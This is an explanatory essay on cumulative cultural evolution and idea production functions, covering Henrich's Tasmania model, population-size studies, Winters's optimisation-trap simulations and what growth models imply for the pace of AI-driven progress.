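# Cultural accumulation, technological recombination and the pace of AI progress

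## What the question asks, and the shapes growth can take

Cumulative culture is knowledge that people learn from one another and improve over generations, until it exceeds what any of them could have invented alone. Languages, medicines, legal systems and machines all grew this way. Derex's encyclopedia entry *Cumulative Culture* (2026) gives the smartphone and the standard model of particle physics as examples of achievements beyond any single person. Much of the improvement comes from recombination, which means joining existing ideas or technologies to make new ones.

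The bicycle shows both cultural accumulation and technological recombination. The earliest bicycles, in the nineteenth century, had two wheels on a frame, and riders pushed them along with their feet. Later makers added pedals, then a chain to the rear wheel, then air-filled tyres. Each maker could build on the previous machine, and wheels and chains had already existed for a long time. Someone who had never seen a bicycle and had to start from iron ore and raw rubber would make little progress towards building one in a lifetime.

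One can argue from these two processes that growth need never stop, because each invention can become part of later ones and so adds to the supply of things to invent. By the same argument, AI that took over the inheriting and the combining could open a new technological frontier very quickly, because an AI system can absorb far more of the written record than a person can and its owner can run many copies of it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that a decade of AI research effort could bring more than 300 years' worth of technological progress at the usual pace.

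The argument conflates three questions: whether growth in what people can do continues indefinitely, whether it speeds up, and whether what holds for human societies also holds for AI systems. Answering yes to one doesn't settle the other two. The first two are the easiest to confuse, and a fairly simple equation is enough to show the difference.

Capability is what a society or an AI system can do, as distinct from how many ideas it holds. Ten thousand bicycle designs that differ only in colour let people travel no further than one design would. Economic data also show a difference between the number of ideas and their effect. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones 2004), a survey of the economics of ideas, points out that the number of US patents granted to American inventors showed no large trend from roughly 1910 to 1990, while income per person kept growing at a fairly constant rate. One explanation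 it reports is that the average new idea raises productivity by a fixed percentage, so a constant number of new ideas per year produces exponential growth in output.

Open-ended growth is growth in capability that has no built-in stopping point. The bicycle alone may not qualify, because a rider's legs supply limited power. But people used its parts in other machines. The Wright brothers, who ran a bicycle shop, drove the propellers of their first aeroplane with chains. One technology can level off while the system that produced it keeps advancing. Derex describes a recent proposal to study human culture in terms of open-endedness, defined as a capacity to keep generating novel and increasingly diverse outputs, with no rate specified.

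The usual argument for expecting no stopping point doesn't establish the pace of progress either. Twenty objects, such as the steps in assembling a computer chip, can be ordered in about 10^18 ways. Jones notes that someone who had tried one ordering every second since the universe began would have covered less than a fifth of them. The search space, meaning the set of possible solutions that a process explores, is for practical purposes inexhaustible. But Jones also repeats a reply attributed to the economist George Akerlof, who wondered how many of the combinations are like chicken ice cream. If few combinations in a huge space are good, inventors could keep searching forever and find useful ones very slowly.

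### The idea production function

To get at speed, economists use an idea production function, an equation that gives the rate of new ideas from research effort and the existing stock of ideas. The standard form goes back to Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^φ

A is the stock of ideas, or the level of technology, and dA/dt is how much it grows per unit of time. L is research effort, for instance the number of researchers. The constant δ (delta) sets the overall productivity of research in the chosen units. The equation uses the total stock of ideas rather than the stock per researcher because using an idea doesn't leave less of it for others. A thousand factories can follow the same chip design at once.

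The two exponents, λ (lambda) and φ (phi), are elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input changes by one per cent and the others stay the same. With λ = 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many new ideas, but with λ = 0.75 they produce only about 68 per cent more. λ is likely to be below 1 if some researchers duplicate each other's work.

The returns parameter φ measures how strongly the existing stock of ideas helps or hinders the search for new ones, at constant research effort. Jones describes two opposing effects. Earlier discoveries give researchers tools and concepts, which pushes φ up (the "standing on shoulders" effect), but they also use up the easy finds, which pushes φ down. If φ is positive, the first effect is stronger, and a researcher today produces more new ideas than one who had fewer ideas to build on. A positive φ does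 not imply that technology grows at a steady percentage rate, let alone a rising one.

Several influential models of the early 1990s, beginning with Paul Romer's, set φ to exactly 1. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to the number of researchers, so a growing population should bring ever faster growth in income per person. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, a short comparison of these models, says this prediction conflicts strongly with twentieth-century evidence. His own version allowed φ to be less than 1.

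### Three values of φ

Suppose research effort never changes and the first doubling of A takes one year. What happens next depends entirely on φ.

Each doubling of the stock requires twice as many additions as the one before. If φ = 0.5, doubling the stock raises the flow of new ideas by a factor of 2^0.5, or 1.41. Twice the work at 1.41 times the speed means that each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the last. If φ = 1, the flow doubles along with the work, and each doubling takes a year. If φ = 1.5, the flow rises by a factor of 2.83, so the second doubling takes 0.71 of a year, the third takes half a year, and so on. These intervals shrink fast enough that infinitely many of them add up to about 3.4 years.

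| φ | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for the first ten doublings | Growth at constant research effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as long | about 75 years | continues, at a falling percentage rate |
| 1 | the same time | 10 years | continues, at a constant percentage rate |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times as long | about 3.3 years | reaches infinity after about 3.4 years |

In the slow case, the eleventh doubling takes 32 years and the twenty-first takes about a thousand, but A still eventually passes any given level. This is true even when φ is negative (at φ = −1, each doubling takes four times as long as the last). Open-ended growth is therefore compatible with all three rows of the table, so we can't infer the value of φ from an argument that human culture has no stopping point.

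Jones writes that an economy with φ below 1 and no population growth cannot sustain exponential growth. The level of technology in such an economy keeps rising while its percentage growth rate drifts towards zero, so the claim does not mean that progress ends.

Acceleration also doesn't imply open-ended growth, since a system can accelerate for a while and then reach a ceiling. The equation has no term for a ceiling or for loss, so A rises as long as anyone does research. Derex notes that real populations can lose tools and skills when they become too small or isolated. To establish whether growth is open-ended, one therefore has to look outside the equation, at how societies keep knowledge and whether they run out of problems worth solving.

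### Why real systems leave the explosive curve

No real quantity reaches infinity. In the third case, the twentieth doubling would take about twelve hours and the fortieth about 43 seconds. Long before doublings became that short, the time needed to build a prototype or finish an experiment would slow growth.

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, give the date of the explosion as a formula. In the notation used above, and with δ·L^λ equal to 1, a stock that starts at A₀ becomes infinite at

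t* = 1 / [(φ − 1) · A₀^(φ − 1)]

for any φ above 1. They then list reasons why an economy might never follow the curve that far. Some essential task may resist automation, in which case the scarce human labour holds everything else back. Search itself may get harder, which amounts to saying that φ is not above 1 after all, or does not stay there. On this point they make an observation that matters for AI in particular. Human researchers spend ever longer learning what their predecessors found, and a machine that can take in much more of that stock may escape the burden. The fish in the pond are the same whoever is fishing.

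Their remaining technical objection is that natural laws limit how much some inputs can improve. Computation speeds have risen by a factor of about 10^11 since the Second World War, but power plants have improved only modestly because thermodynamics limits how much work they can get from heat. If production needs both, the input that is hard to improve determines how fast output grows. Aghion, Jones and Jones treat computing as a cautionary case because its enormous gains did not accelerate economic growth.

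These objections are good ones against growth to infinity but weaker against a burst of growth. A process with φ = 1.5 that left the curve after ten doublings would still have multiplied A a thousandfold in a little over three years, so it matters how many doublings happen before a bottleneck takes hold. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two ideas in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They use "intelligence explosion" for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, and the weaker term "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that keeps speeding up without growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. Self-sustaining acceleration means φ is greater than 1 in the equation above. The researchers add that the elasticities may change along the way, so an acceleration that sustains itself today may not do so forever.

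### Acceleration from outside

The discussion so far has held research effort, L, constant, which no society has done for long. If research effort grows at a steady rate n and φ is below 1, technology eventually grows at the rate λn/(1 − φ). With λ = 1, φ = 0.5 and a research workforce that expands by 2 per cent a year, A grows by 4 per cent a year. This growth stays exponential because the workforce keeps expanding. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) states the general principle that an economy's long-run growth rate equals the growth rate of its research effort multiplied by the strength of increasing returns.

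A single jump in research effort has a different result. If φ is again 0.5, with λ = 1, and the number of researchers rises tenfold at the start and stays there, the first doubling takes about five weeks. A century later, technology is at nearly a hundred times the level it would otherwise have reached, but it is growing at about 2 per cent a year, almost exactly the rate it would have had without the extra researchers. An observer who saw only the first few months could easily mistake this very large one-off gain for lasting faster growth.

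Growth can also keep accelerating without becoming infinite at any date. If φ = 1 and the number of researchers grows exponentially, the growth rate also rises exponentially but stays finite. Trammell and Korinek include this possibility in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, their survey of what standard models allow. They find that in these models AI could lower the growth rate, raise it permanently, push it up without limit, or produce infinite output in finite time.

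The estimate of 300 years of progress in a decade describes an acceleration driven by rising research effort. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses the same equation, written with the growth rate of A on the left and an exponent β equal to 1 − φ. Its baseline has research effort growing by 4 per cent a year, technology growing by 1.25 per cent a year, and λ at three quarters. This implies a φ of about −1.4, far below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. The projected fiftyfold rise in productivity comes from AI research effort that grows much faster than 4 per cent a year. A very fast decade is therefore possible without φ above 1, provided that effort keeps multiplying and inventors can find and test the results at that speed.

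To work out whether better AI could itself supply the extra effort, and so close the loop, we need a version of the equation that includes AI capability as an input. We can't assume that the value of φ for the whole economy applies, because φ depends on the field and on the scale used to measure A. Suppose a constant team of programmers halves, every year, the computing power that a chess program needs to play at a given strength. Then φ is 1 if A measures efficiency, which doubles each year, but 0 if A is a rating that rises by a fixed number of points with each halving. In *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of methods for fitting the equation, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) warn that the right choice of scale is often unclear. They find research effort no easier to measure, since a count of programmers, for example, leaves out the computing power used in experiments.

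A constant φ may be the wrong assumption. Jones, who helped make the equation standard, wrote in 2004 that economists had little reason to believe its form was correct. Research productivity need not change smoothly as ideas accumulate. One discovery can make many others possible, and he suggested that decoding the human genome might do so. Progress can also stall without warning, as it did with travel time from New York to San Francisco.

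## How culture retains skills and improves them

Skills can be lost, unlike the stock of ideas in the idea production function. They last only while people keep learning them, and each learner may get something wrong.

Researchers who study cultural evolution call the build-up of useful changes to a tool or practice the ratchet effect, after the toothed wheel that turns one way and can't slip back. Changes build up when learners copy each one well enough for it to survive until somebody makes the next. This requires skilled people to learn from, learners who copy them, some variation in the results, and a tendency to copy the better results. Nothing improves without variation, and if the copying is too poor, each generation spends its effort getting back to where the last one was.

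### How accurate copying has to be

If making a fishing net takes 20 steps and learners get each step right 95 per cent of the time, only 36 per cent of them will learn the whole method. At 99 per cent per step, 82 per cent will. Derex cites Lewis and Laland (2012) for the view that accurate transmission, through imitation or teaching, is essential to cumulative culture. According to *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit Facilitates the Human Capacity*, this is because people who copy badly have to reinvent large parts of what they learn, and the time and effort this takes limit how much knowledge a culture can hold.

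In the simulations in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, social learning that was already widespread at the start persisted under a wide range of conditions once copying fidelity passed 0.85. Fidelity had to be close to perfect if most individuals began by learning alone. The modellers deliberately biased the simulation against social learning, so the exact figures mean little.

Not every skill needs such accuracy. In later experiments that Derex describes, people improved simple tools without copying the manufacturing steps, because they could infer them from the finished object. This is much easier with a pot than with a medicine, which shows very little of how it was made. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* lists language, simplified steps and teaching among the ways societies can copy skills more accurately. Many hunter-gatherers teach by letting children watch, sometimes slowing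 the movements down, while compulsory schooling arose in response to the Industrial Revolution.

Learners don't have to understand what they copy, provided they can tell which version works better. Derex, Bonnefon, Boyd and Mesoudi (2019) had people try, one after another, to make a wheel go faster. According to *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators*, the wheels sped up over several of these laboratory "generations", but the participants gained no understanding of the physics behind their solutions. Derex cautions that the findings don't rule out a role for causal reasoning. Success is also easier to copy when people can see who succeeded. A wheel's speed is easy to measure, but a healer choosing between two remedies may wait weeks for an ambiguous result.

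### Henrich's model

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, put copying loss and the number of learners into a single equation. Suppose, for example, that N people learn to make nets by trying to copy the best net-maker of the previous generation. Most fall short, and the most common result is below the expert's skill by an amount α (alpha), the copying loss. The results also have a spread, β (beta), because learners misread the expert in different ways. A few end up better than the expert through luck or experiment.

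Henrich assumed that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. The best of N draws from this curve lies, on average, β(0.577 + ln N) above its most common value, where ln is the natural logarithm. The most common value here is the expert's skill minus α. The best new net-maker therefore differs from the old expert by

Δ = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

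The next generation copies this new expert, and the same change happens again. Average skill trails the best by a constant gap, β ln N, so it moves by the same amount each generation. (Henrich himself derived the change in the average from the Price equation, a general accounting rule for evolving populations.)

Skill improves if Δ is positive, which requires more learners than a critical number:

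N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

If the copying loss is seven times the spread, N* is about 616. If it is eight times the spread, N* is about 1,670.

| α/β | Critical number of learners | Change per generation, 4,000 learners | Change per generation, 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 227 | +2.9β | +1.5β |
| 7 | 616 | +1.9β | +0.5β |
| 8 | 1,670 | +0.9β | −0.5β |
| 9 | 4,550 | −0.1β | −1.5β |

When a population shrinks from 4,000 learners to 1,000, it starts to lose a skill with a ratio of 8, while a skill with a ratio of 7 keeps improving, but more slowly. A population can therefore lose its hardest techniques while getting better at easier ones.

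Because the number of learners enters through a logarithm, doubling it adds only 0.69β per generation. Reducing the copying loss by β has the same effect as multiplying the number of learners by 2.7, so a good teacher or a clear manual can substitute for a great many learners. Variation among learners also helps, because if everyone made the same mistake, nobody would surpass the expert. When copying is perfect, α and β are both zero, so making a million identical copies of a computer program does not improve it.

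N is the number of people who learn from one another, which may be far larger than the population of one village if its inhabitants trade and travel. If α and β were fixed, skill would rise or fall forever. Henrich expects the ratio of α to β to be higher for harder skills, so a population settles at the level of difficulty that its size can sustain.

Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) broadened the idea into the collective brain hypothesis. They argue that a society's inventions come from many people building on each other's work, and depend less on exceptional individuals than on how people are connected. In the 2004 equation, having more people in contact raises N, better teaching lowers α, and more varied approaches raise β.

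### Tasmania

Henrich used the model to explain a puzzle in Tasmanian archaeology. People walked to Tasmania from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, by Henrich's account, while Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had hundreds more. The Tasmanians no longer made bone tools, though their ancestors had done so at least 18,000 years ago. At Rocky Cape, layers from 7,000 years ago contain one bone tool for every three stone ones. By 4,000 years ago the ratio was one to 15, and bone tools disappeared from the record soon afterwards. Stone tools became somewhat finer over the same period, and the model allows for this mixture of loss and improvement.

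About 4,000 people lived in Tasmania at European contact. Henrich left out children and, because men and women did different work, counted only one sex for a typical skill. This made N 1,000, or 800 without older people, who seldom learned anything new. Both numbers fall between the critical values for α/β ratios of 7 and 8. But nobody had measured α or β for any Tasmanian skill, so the fit doesn't test the model.

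Other archaeologists had suggested that Tasmanians gave up tools that were no longer worth the effort in a cold maritime climate. Henrich countered with the example of Tierra del Fuego, which lies ten degrees further south. Its people also hunted seals, but they wore sewn capes and made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven tools. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in touch with larger groups to the north. The comparison weakens the climate explanation, although two places so far apart differ in many other ways.

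Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, doubt that Tasmanians lost complex skills. They write that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that making one meant breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians continued to weave baskets, build bark canoes and mine ochre, all of which are harder. This objection is important because the model predicts that the hardest skills are lost first. Henrich's best answer is that some of the bone tools were probably used to make warm clothing, so a more difficult craft may have disappeared too.

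The two sides also interpret much of the other evidence differently. Vaesen and colleagues consider the canoes seaworthy, while Henrich considers them crude rafts. Henrich thought that Tasmanians had also given up fishing, but another archaeologist has suggested that the old fish bones came from the stomachs of seals. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied to the critique in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*. They left Tasmania for a separate paper and argued that little in the theory depends on it. Tasmania illustrates the model well, but the present evidence supports the model only weakly.

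### Whether larger populations have better tools

A better test compares many populations. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (Kline and Boyd, 2010) compares the fishing and shellfish-gathering equipment of ten Pacific island groups around the time of early European contact. Because the sea limits who can learn from whom, an island group's population is a fair proxy for N. The researchers counted the tools and their working parts. The science writer Ridley gives two examples from their scoring. A stick for prying clams off a reef counts as one part, and a baited bamboo crab trap counts as 16. Larger populations had more varied and more complicated equipment.

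The correlation rests on only ten cases, and Read (2012) disputes the conclusion in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity*. The correlation also has more than one possible cause. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* points out that large groups invent more tools because they contain more inventors, so the pattern could appear even if nobody ever lost a skill in copying. Causation could also run the other way, since better fishing gear can feed more people.

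Results elsewhere depend on how people get their food. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* found that, among 40 small-scale farming and herding groups, population size accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in the number of food-getting tools and 39 per cent in their total number of parts. The risk of food running out made no significant difference. Among hunter-gatherers in western North America, however, Collard, Buchanan and colleagues (2013) found in *Risk, mobility or population size* that the environment was a better predictor than population size. *Tool use as adaptation* explains that specialised tools help protect people against shortages where food supplies are unreliable.

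Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival factor. Two of them supported an effect of population size. They argue that even those two results may reflect specialisation, because a large society can support full-time blacksmiths and carpenters, who become skilled through constant practice.

In their reply, Henrich and colleagues criticize the data behind the negative results. Several of those studies used the same or very similar datasets, and one contained no empirical test. One study treated nine groups of Shoshone, a people of the western United States, as separate populations, even though they intermarried and held rituals together. Most of the negative studies also took their population figures from a poor source, which matched reliable counts for only one of 15 Californian groups. For another of these groups, it listed 360 people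 when the reliable count was 3,900. Errors of this size could easily hide a real relationship.

This criticism is convincing, but it shows only that the negative studies are uninformative, not that they support the hypothesis. It also shows that the hypothesis is hard to refute. If the effect depends on how many people share knowledge, and nobody can measure that number well, a defender can explain away almost any failed test by saying that the groups were in contact. That explanation is hardest to defend for remote islands, which is why the small Pacific sample is so important to the debate.

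### Whom people learn from

Vaesen and colleagues also object on theoretical grounds to Henrich's model, in which everyone copies the single most skilled person. In simulations where learners copied only a parent, or whatever behaviour was most common, population size had no effect on skill. They add that field studies suggest children in small-scale societies learn mainly from their parents.

The 2004 paper already included a version of the model in which people copy the expert a proportion p of the time and their parents otherwise. Progress then slows to p times its former rate, but the critical number of learners, N*, stays the same. This result assumes that children lose no skill on average when they learn from their parents, which seems generous. But even if they lose as much as they would when learning from an expert, the population can sustain the skill as long as more than N* learners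 copy the expert. If half of all learners do so, the critical population at most doubles. The objection is therefore serious only if people hardly ever learn from experts.

People seem to revise what their parents taught them by learning from others fairly often. Henrich and colleagues point out that the Aka, foragers in central Africa, told researchers they had learned most skills from a parent, yet the same study reports that boys learned to hunt elephants from great hunters. Elsewhere in the Congo Basin, Robert Aunger compared the food taboos of parents and their grown children and found that the children had changed theirs. When asked who taught them a skill, people may name the parent who taught them first and leave out those who later helped them improve.

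Vaesen and colleagues suggest that a population short of experts could also practise more or accept slightly worse nets. This must work for some tools, but others must fail completely when one skill is lost, as Henrich and colleagues reply. A bow, for example, is useless to people who have forgotten how to make the string.

At least one study has tried to measure α and β in the field. Bell (2015), whose work the reply describes, studied women in Tonga who were learning a difficult weaving technique. Their skills followed a Gumbel distribution, and his estimates implied that a community could plausibly lose the technique if its instructors weren't skilled enough. Tongans had lost it after European contact, and weavers began to reconstruct it from a tattered specimen in a museum.

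### Groups in the laboratory

To test the effect of group size, Derex and colleagues (2013) assigned 366 male students to groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16, according to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*. The students watched demonstrations of how to draw an arrowhead and a fishing net on a computer, then had 15 rounds to copy or improve the designs. The net was more complex and earned more, but small groups were much more likely to abandon it for the arrowhead. Science News' *Bigger numbers, not better brains, smarten human cultures* reports that larger groups also improved their designs more often.

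Andersson and Read (2014) reanalysed the same data in *Group size and cultural complexity* and concluded that larger groups had performed worse. Whichever analysis is right, the task is about maintaining a complex technology, as *Complexity and technological evolution* observes. It doesn't test whether groups develop more complex ones.

Other teams have used knots, jigsaw puzzles and virtual totem poles, and Henrich and colleagues report that larger groups generally did better. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* found the opposite with paper aeroplanes. The planes flew farther over the generations when each participant had one person to learn from, but not when they had two or four, even though the larger sets included better planes. The researchers suspect that the extra examples overloaded people's memory. Henrich's equation holds α constant as N grows,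 but α may also have grown in this experiment.

In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) kept group size at six and varied the contact between members. Each player had 72 trials to mix a remedy for a virus, choosing three ingredients at a time from an initial six. Certain mixtures unlocked better ingredients along two separate paths. After three steps along one path, a player could advance only by adding the third-step ingredient from the other path.

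In fully connected groups, everyone saw the other five players' remedies after every trial. Half of these groups reached the third step on path A and one in three reached it on path B, but none did both. In partially connected groups, the players worked in three pairs, and from the 36th trial onwards individuals occasionally visited another pair. Of these groups, 58 per cent reached the third step on both paths, and all of those then combined the two.

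The fully connected players had copied each other too readily. In almost 70 per cent of cases, players adopted a useful new ingredient within two trials of its discovery. The whole group then followed one path, and the early steps of the other path looked like a waste of trials. These groups led at first, but on average they produced their best remedy after only 35 trials and did not improve on it.

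The result depends on the kind of problem. Derex and Boyd designed the game so that players had to combine the paths, whereas in an earlier experiment by Mason and Watts, players searching a map could jump from any point to any other, and better-connected groups did better. The remedy game also made learning effortless, so the isolated pairs avoided the copying losses that Henrich's equation predicts for small populations. Derex and Boyd expect an intermediate amount of contact to work best outside the laboratory. The best amount would depend on how easily people lose the skills and how much they could gain by combining separate lines of work.

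## When accumulation stays open-ended

Many animals build on what earlier generations passed down, but their cultures eventually stop developing. *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (Morgan and Feldman, 2024) compares human culture with animal cultures and with two other ways parents pass on more than their genes. One is epigenetic inheritance, in which offspring inherit chemical changes that affect how their genes work. The other is parental effects, such as a mother's diet affecting how her young grow.

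Animal cultures can accumulate changes. ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* gives the example of the leafcutter ant queen, who takes a mouthful of her mother's fungus when she leaves to start a new colony. Ants have done this for millions of years, and their fungus now differs genetically from the wild kind. Humpback whale songs spread between groups and become more complex, although The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?* describes that complexity as rising and falling over many generations of singers.

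Morgan and Feldman conclude that neither accumulation nor accurate copying is unique to humans, so neither is likely to explain why human culture is so powerful. They assess seven other candidates and choose scope, the range of things that a population can inherit. Morgan told ASU News that animal cultures, epigenetic inheritance and parental effects all run into constraints that halt them, but that human culture has not run into such constraints. Two of the other candidates concern where new variants come from: people can pass on what they learn during their lives, and they can invent with a purpose instead of varying at random. A third is that people can learn from anyone, while genes come only from parents. The remaining three are the effects of culture on an individual's fitness, on the success of genes and on the course of evolution.

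Saying that human culture kept growing because it is open-ended is nearly circular, unless researchers can identify open-endedness without looking at the growth. Morgan and Feldman's hypothesis about its cognitive basis might allow that. They suggest that people can plan long sequences of goals within goals, which animals may be unable to imagine. Morgan's example is making breakfast for his sons, where fetching the pots, measuring the ingredients and cooking each have their own steps, all in a fixed order. Psychologists could test for this ability directly, so the hypothesis is falsifiable.

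Another explanation is that apes don't copy techniques from each other. According to this theory, a chimpanzee that watches others crack nuts learns that nuts and stones are worth attention, then works out the technique for itself. If so, chimpanzee culture can't go much beyond the species' "zone of latent solutions", the behaviours that each member could invent alone. Borg, Buskell and colleagues (2022), in *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution*, favour this account and suggest that copying "know-how" was a key human advance. They disagree with Morgan and Feldman about how much ape culture accumulates, but both accounts imply that the accumulation is bounded. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, put more weight on social life. They argue that hunter-gatherers' mobility, division of labour and cooperation with unrelated people came first, and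 that skills such as teaching and accurate copying evolved as adaptations to this way of life.

These explanations are compatible, and nobody has yet shown how much each contributes. Borg and colleagues use the term "evolved open-endedness" for the idea that evolution produced the capacity for open-ended change. On their account, early culture gave an advantage to better learners, who built a richer culture for their children to learn from.

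### The optimisation trap

Cultural accumulation can also stop because a culture has solved its problem. *Escaping optimization traps* (Winters, 2019) describes an experiment in which homing pigeons found the quickest route only when they could learn from other birds. Once they had found it, they had nothing left to improve, and pigeons don't apply what they learn about routes to anything else. Winters calls this an optimisation trap.

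He built a model to study how a population might escape. It has 100 simulated people, each with a problem and a solution, both strings of 0s and 1s. The fit between them depends on how many single-digit edits would turn the solution into the problem. Turning 101 into 1011, for example, takes one edit. At each step, a person tinkers with the current solution or learns one from somebody else. The strength of optimisation is the proportion of the time people choose the best-fitting version instead of picking at random. If the fit is still poor, the person takes the solution to a neighbouring problem.

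When people always chose the best fit, they quickly solved short, easy problems and did not move beyond them. When they chose it 60 per cent of the time, and moved on whenever the mismatch exceeded 20 per cent, solutions kept getting longer and more varied for all 100 generations. When they tolerated a mismatch of up to 60 per cent, growth eventually stalled.

Moving to a new problem leaves room for further improvement because a solution that suited the old problem fits the new one badly. Biologists call the reuse of a trait for a new purpose exaptation, and Winters applies the word to technology. For example, door hinges became ship rudders. The cavity magnetron, which generates microwaves, was vital to early radar but left clutter on the displays. Better devices replaced it in radar, and it is now used mainly in microwave ovens.

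The trap follows partly from Winters's assumption that people leave only the problems they have solved badly. He points out that nobody could get stuck if people moved on at a fixed rate. Real inventors sometimes take up new problems even when their existing technology works well. The Wright brothers drove their propellers with bicycle chains, which already worked well on bicycles. The model therefore shows how success could end a search, but not how often this happens.

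Early on, sharing solutions made people converge on the same ones, much as the fully connected groups did in Derex and Boyd's remedy game. But later, when problems were hard, people who couldn't learn from each other got stuck at a much lower level of complexity than those who could, because changing one digit seldom helped.

*Is the cultural evolution of technology cumulative or combinatorial?* (Winters, 2020) simulated people who could also combine up to four remembered solutions. With perfect inheritance and only small modifications, they solved ever harder problems, but progress slowed. The greatest gains came when people could both combine and modify solutions and about half of each new generation inherited none. Growth then came in bursts separated by long flat periods. Winters argues that some forgetting frees people from inherited solutions and lets them explore more distant ones.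 When nobody inherited anything, growth by combination hit a ceiling because each generation had to start again. The benefit of forgetting may not carry over to real skills, since the simulated people could search all the combinations in their memory at every step.

### When problems and culture evolve together

In the 2019 model, people moved between problems that cost nothing to take on. *Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution* (Winters and Charbonneau, 2026) adds costs and follows a whole society at once, using a model first circulated in 2025.

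A string of 0s and 1s represents the society's culture, meaning all its techniques, artefacts, norms and knowledge. A second string, called the search space, represents its needs, problems and goals. Both strings begin with two digits, and a longer string means greater complexity. Effectiveness, E, measures how well the culture fits the problems. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the number of edits needed to make the strings match to the length of the longer string.

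If C is the length of the culture string and S the length of the problem string, the society's resources are

R = S·E − C·(1 − E)

The first term is the resources a society gains by handling problems well, and the second is the resources it uses to maintain culture that doesn't fit. If both strings have ten digits and are two edits apart, effectiveness (E) is 0.8 and the society has six units of resources. With 100 digits each and the same effectiveness, it has 60.

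Each unit allows one attempted change. A virtual coin toss determines whether the attempt applies to culture or to the problems, and the attempt deletes, flips or adds a digit with equal probability. Whether the society adopts the change depends on selection. If selection on culture is 0.8, the society adopts every change that makes its culture more effective and 20 per cent of those that don't. At 0.01, it adopts almost every change.

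Selection on problems works in the same way, so a society tends to take up goals that suit what it can already do. Winters and Charbonneau's example is the goal of landing a person on the Moon in the 1960s, when rockets and knowledge of orbital mechanics already existed.

Each society had a reserve of 100 units to survive early losses. A run ended when the reserve was gone, after 10,000 steps, or when the culture string reached 10,000 digits. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of selection strengths.

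| Selection on culture | Selection on problems | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | every society ran out of resources |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | no society lasted 10,000 steps, and cultures stayed simple |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | some lasted 10,000 steps and became fairly complex |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | some grew early and at an accelerating pace |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | most stayed simple or ran out of resources, but a few grew without stopping |

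About 98 per cent of all runs ended because the society ran out of resources. Some of the others survived without growing much, so open-ended growth was even rarer than survival. The 98 per cent figure depends on which settings the researchers tried, many of which had weak selection, so it doesn't estimate a real society's chances. Even with the most successful settings, selection of 0.95 on culture and 0.80 on problems, only about 11 per cent of runs lasted 10,000 steps.

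In the second and third rows, both strings still change, but selection acts strongly on only one of them. The formula for resources explains much of the difference between the two rows. Two strings that match perfectly at ten digits give ten units of resources. If culture then gains five digits that fit no problem, resources fall to about 1.7. If the problems gain five digits instead, resources fall only to about 6.7. A society that faces random new problems therefore has time to adapt, while one that adds random customs soon lacks the resources to maintain them. A formula that penalized extra digits differently might reduce this difference.

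Under the same formula, resources can never exceed the length of the shorter string. A fixed set of problems would therefore limit the resources of even a perfect culture, and new problems could add only so much if the culture stayed fixed. Resources can keep growing only if both strings get longer.

Random changes disturb the match between a society's culture and its problems, which keeps the society from settling into an optimisation trap. Selection then has to restore the match before the harm builds up. Because there are more ways to lengthen a string than to shorten it, selected improvements tend to add complexity. A more complex society with a good match has more resources and can attempt more changes, so growth speeds up.

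Even with this acceleration, complexity can't grow faster than exponentially, because each unit of resources can add at most one digit and resources can't exceed the length of the shorter string. In the idea production function, with complexity as A, this means φ is at most 1. The model's open-ended runs therefore never produce the explosive growth that a φ above 1 would.

### How long stasis can last

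The stone-tool record shows how slowly such growth can start. In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, Paige and Perreault (2024) counted the steps in 62 toolmaking sequences from 57 sites. Until 1.8 million years ago, the sequences had between two and four steps. Over the next 1.2 million years, the maximum rose only to seven. After about 600,000 years ago, it reached 18.

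To judge what toolmakers could do without cumulative culture, the researchers looked at tools made by other primates, by inexperienced human stoneworkers and by random flaking, according to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024). They concluded that cumulative culture probably began around the time of the sharp rise. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* also places the earliest evidence of cumulative culture between about 750,000 and 125,000 years ago, partly because of the first tools with handles. Attaching a stone point to a spear required preparing the parts separately and using an adhesive, which is very hard to learn just by watching.

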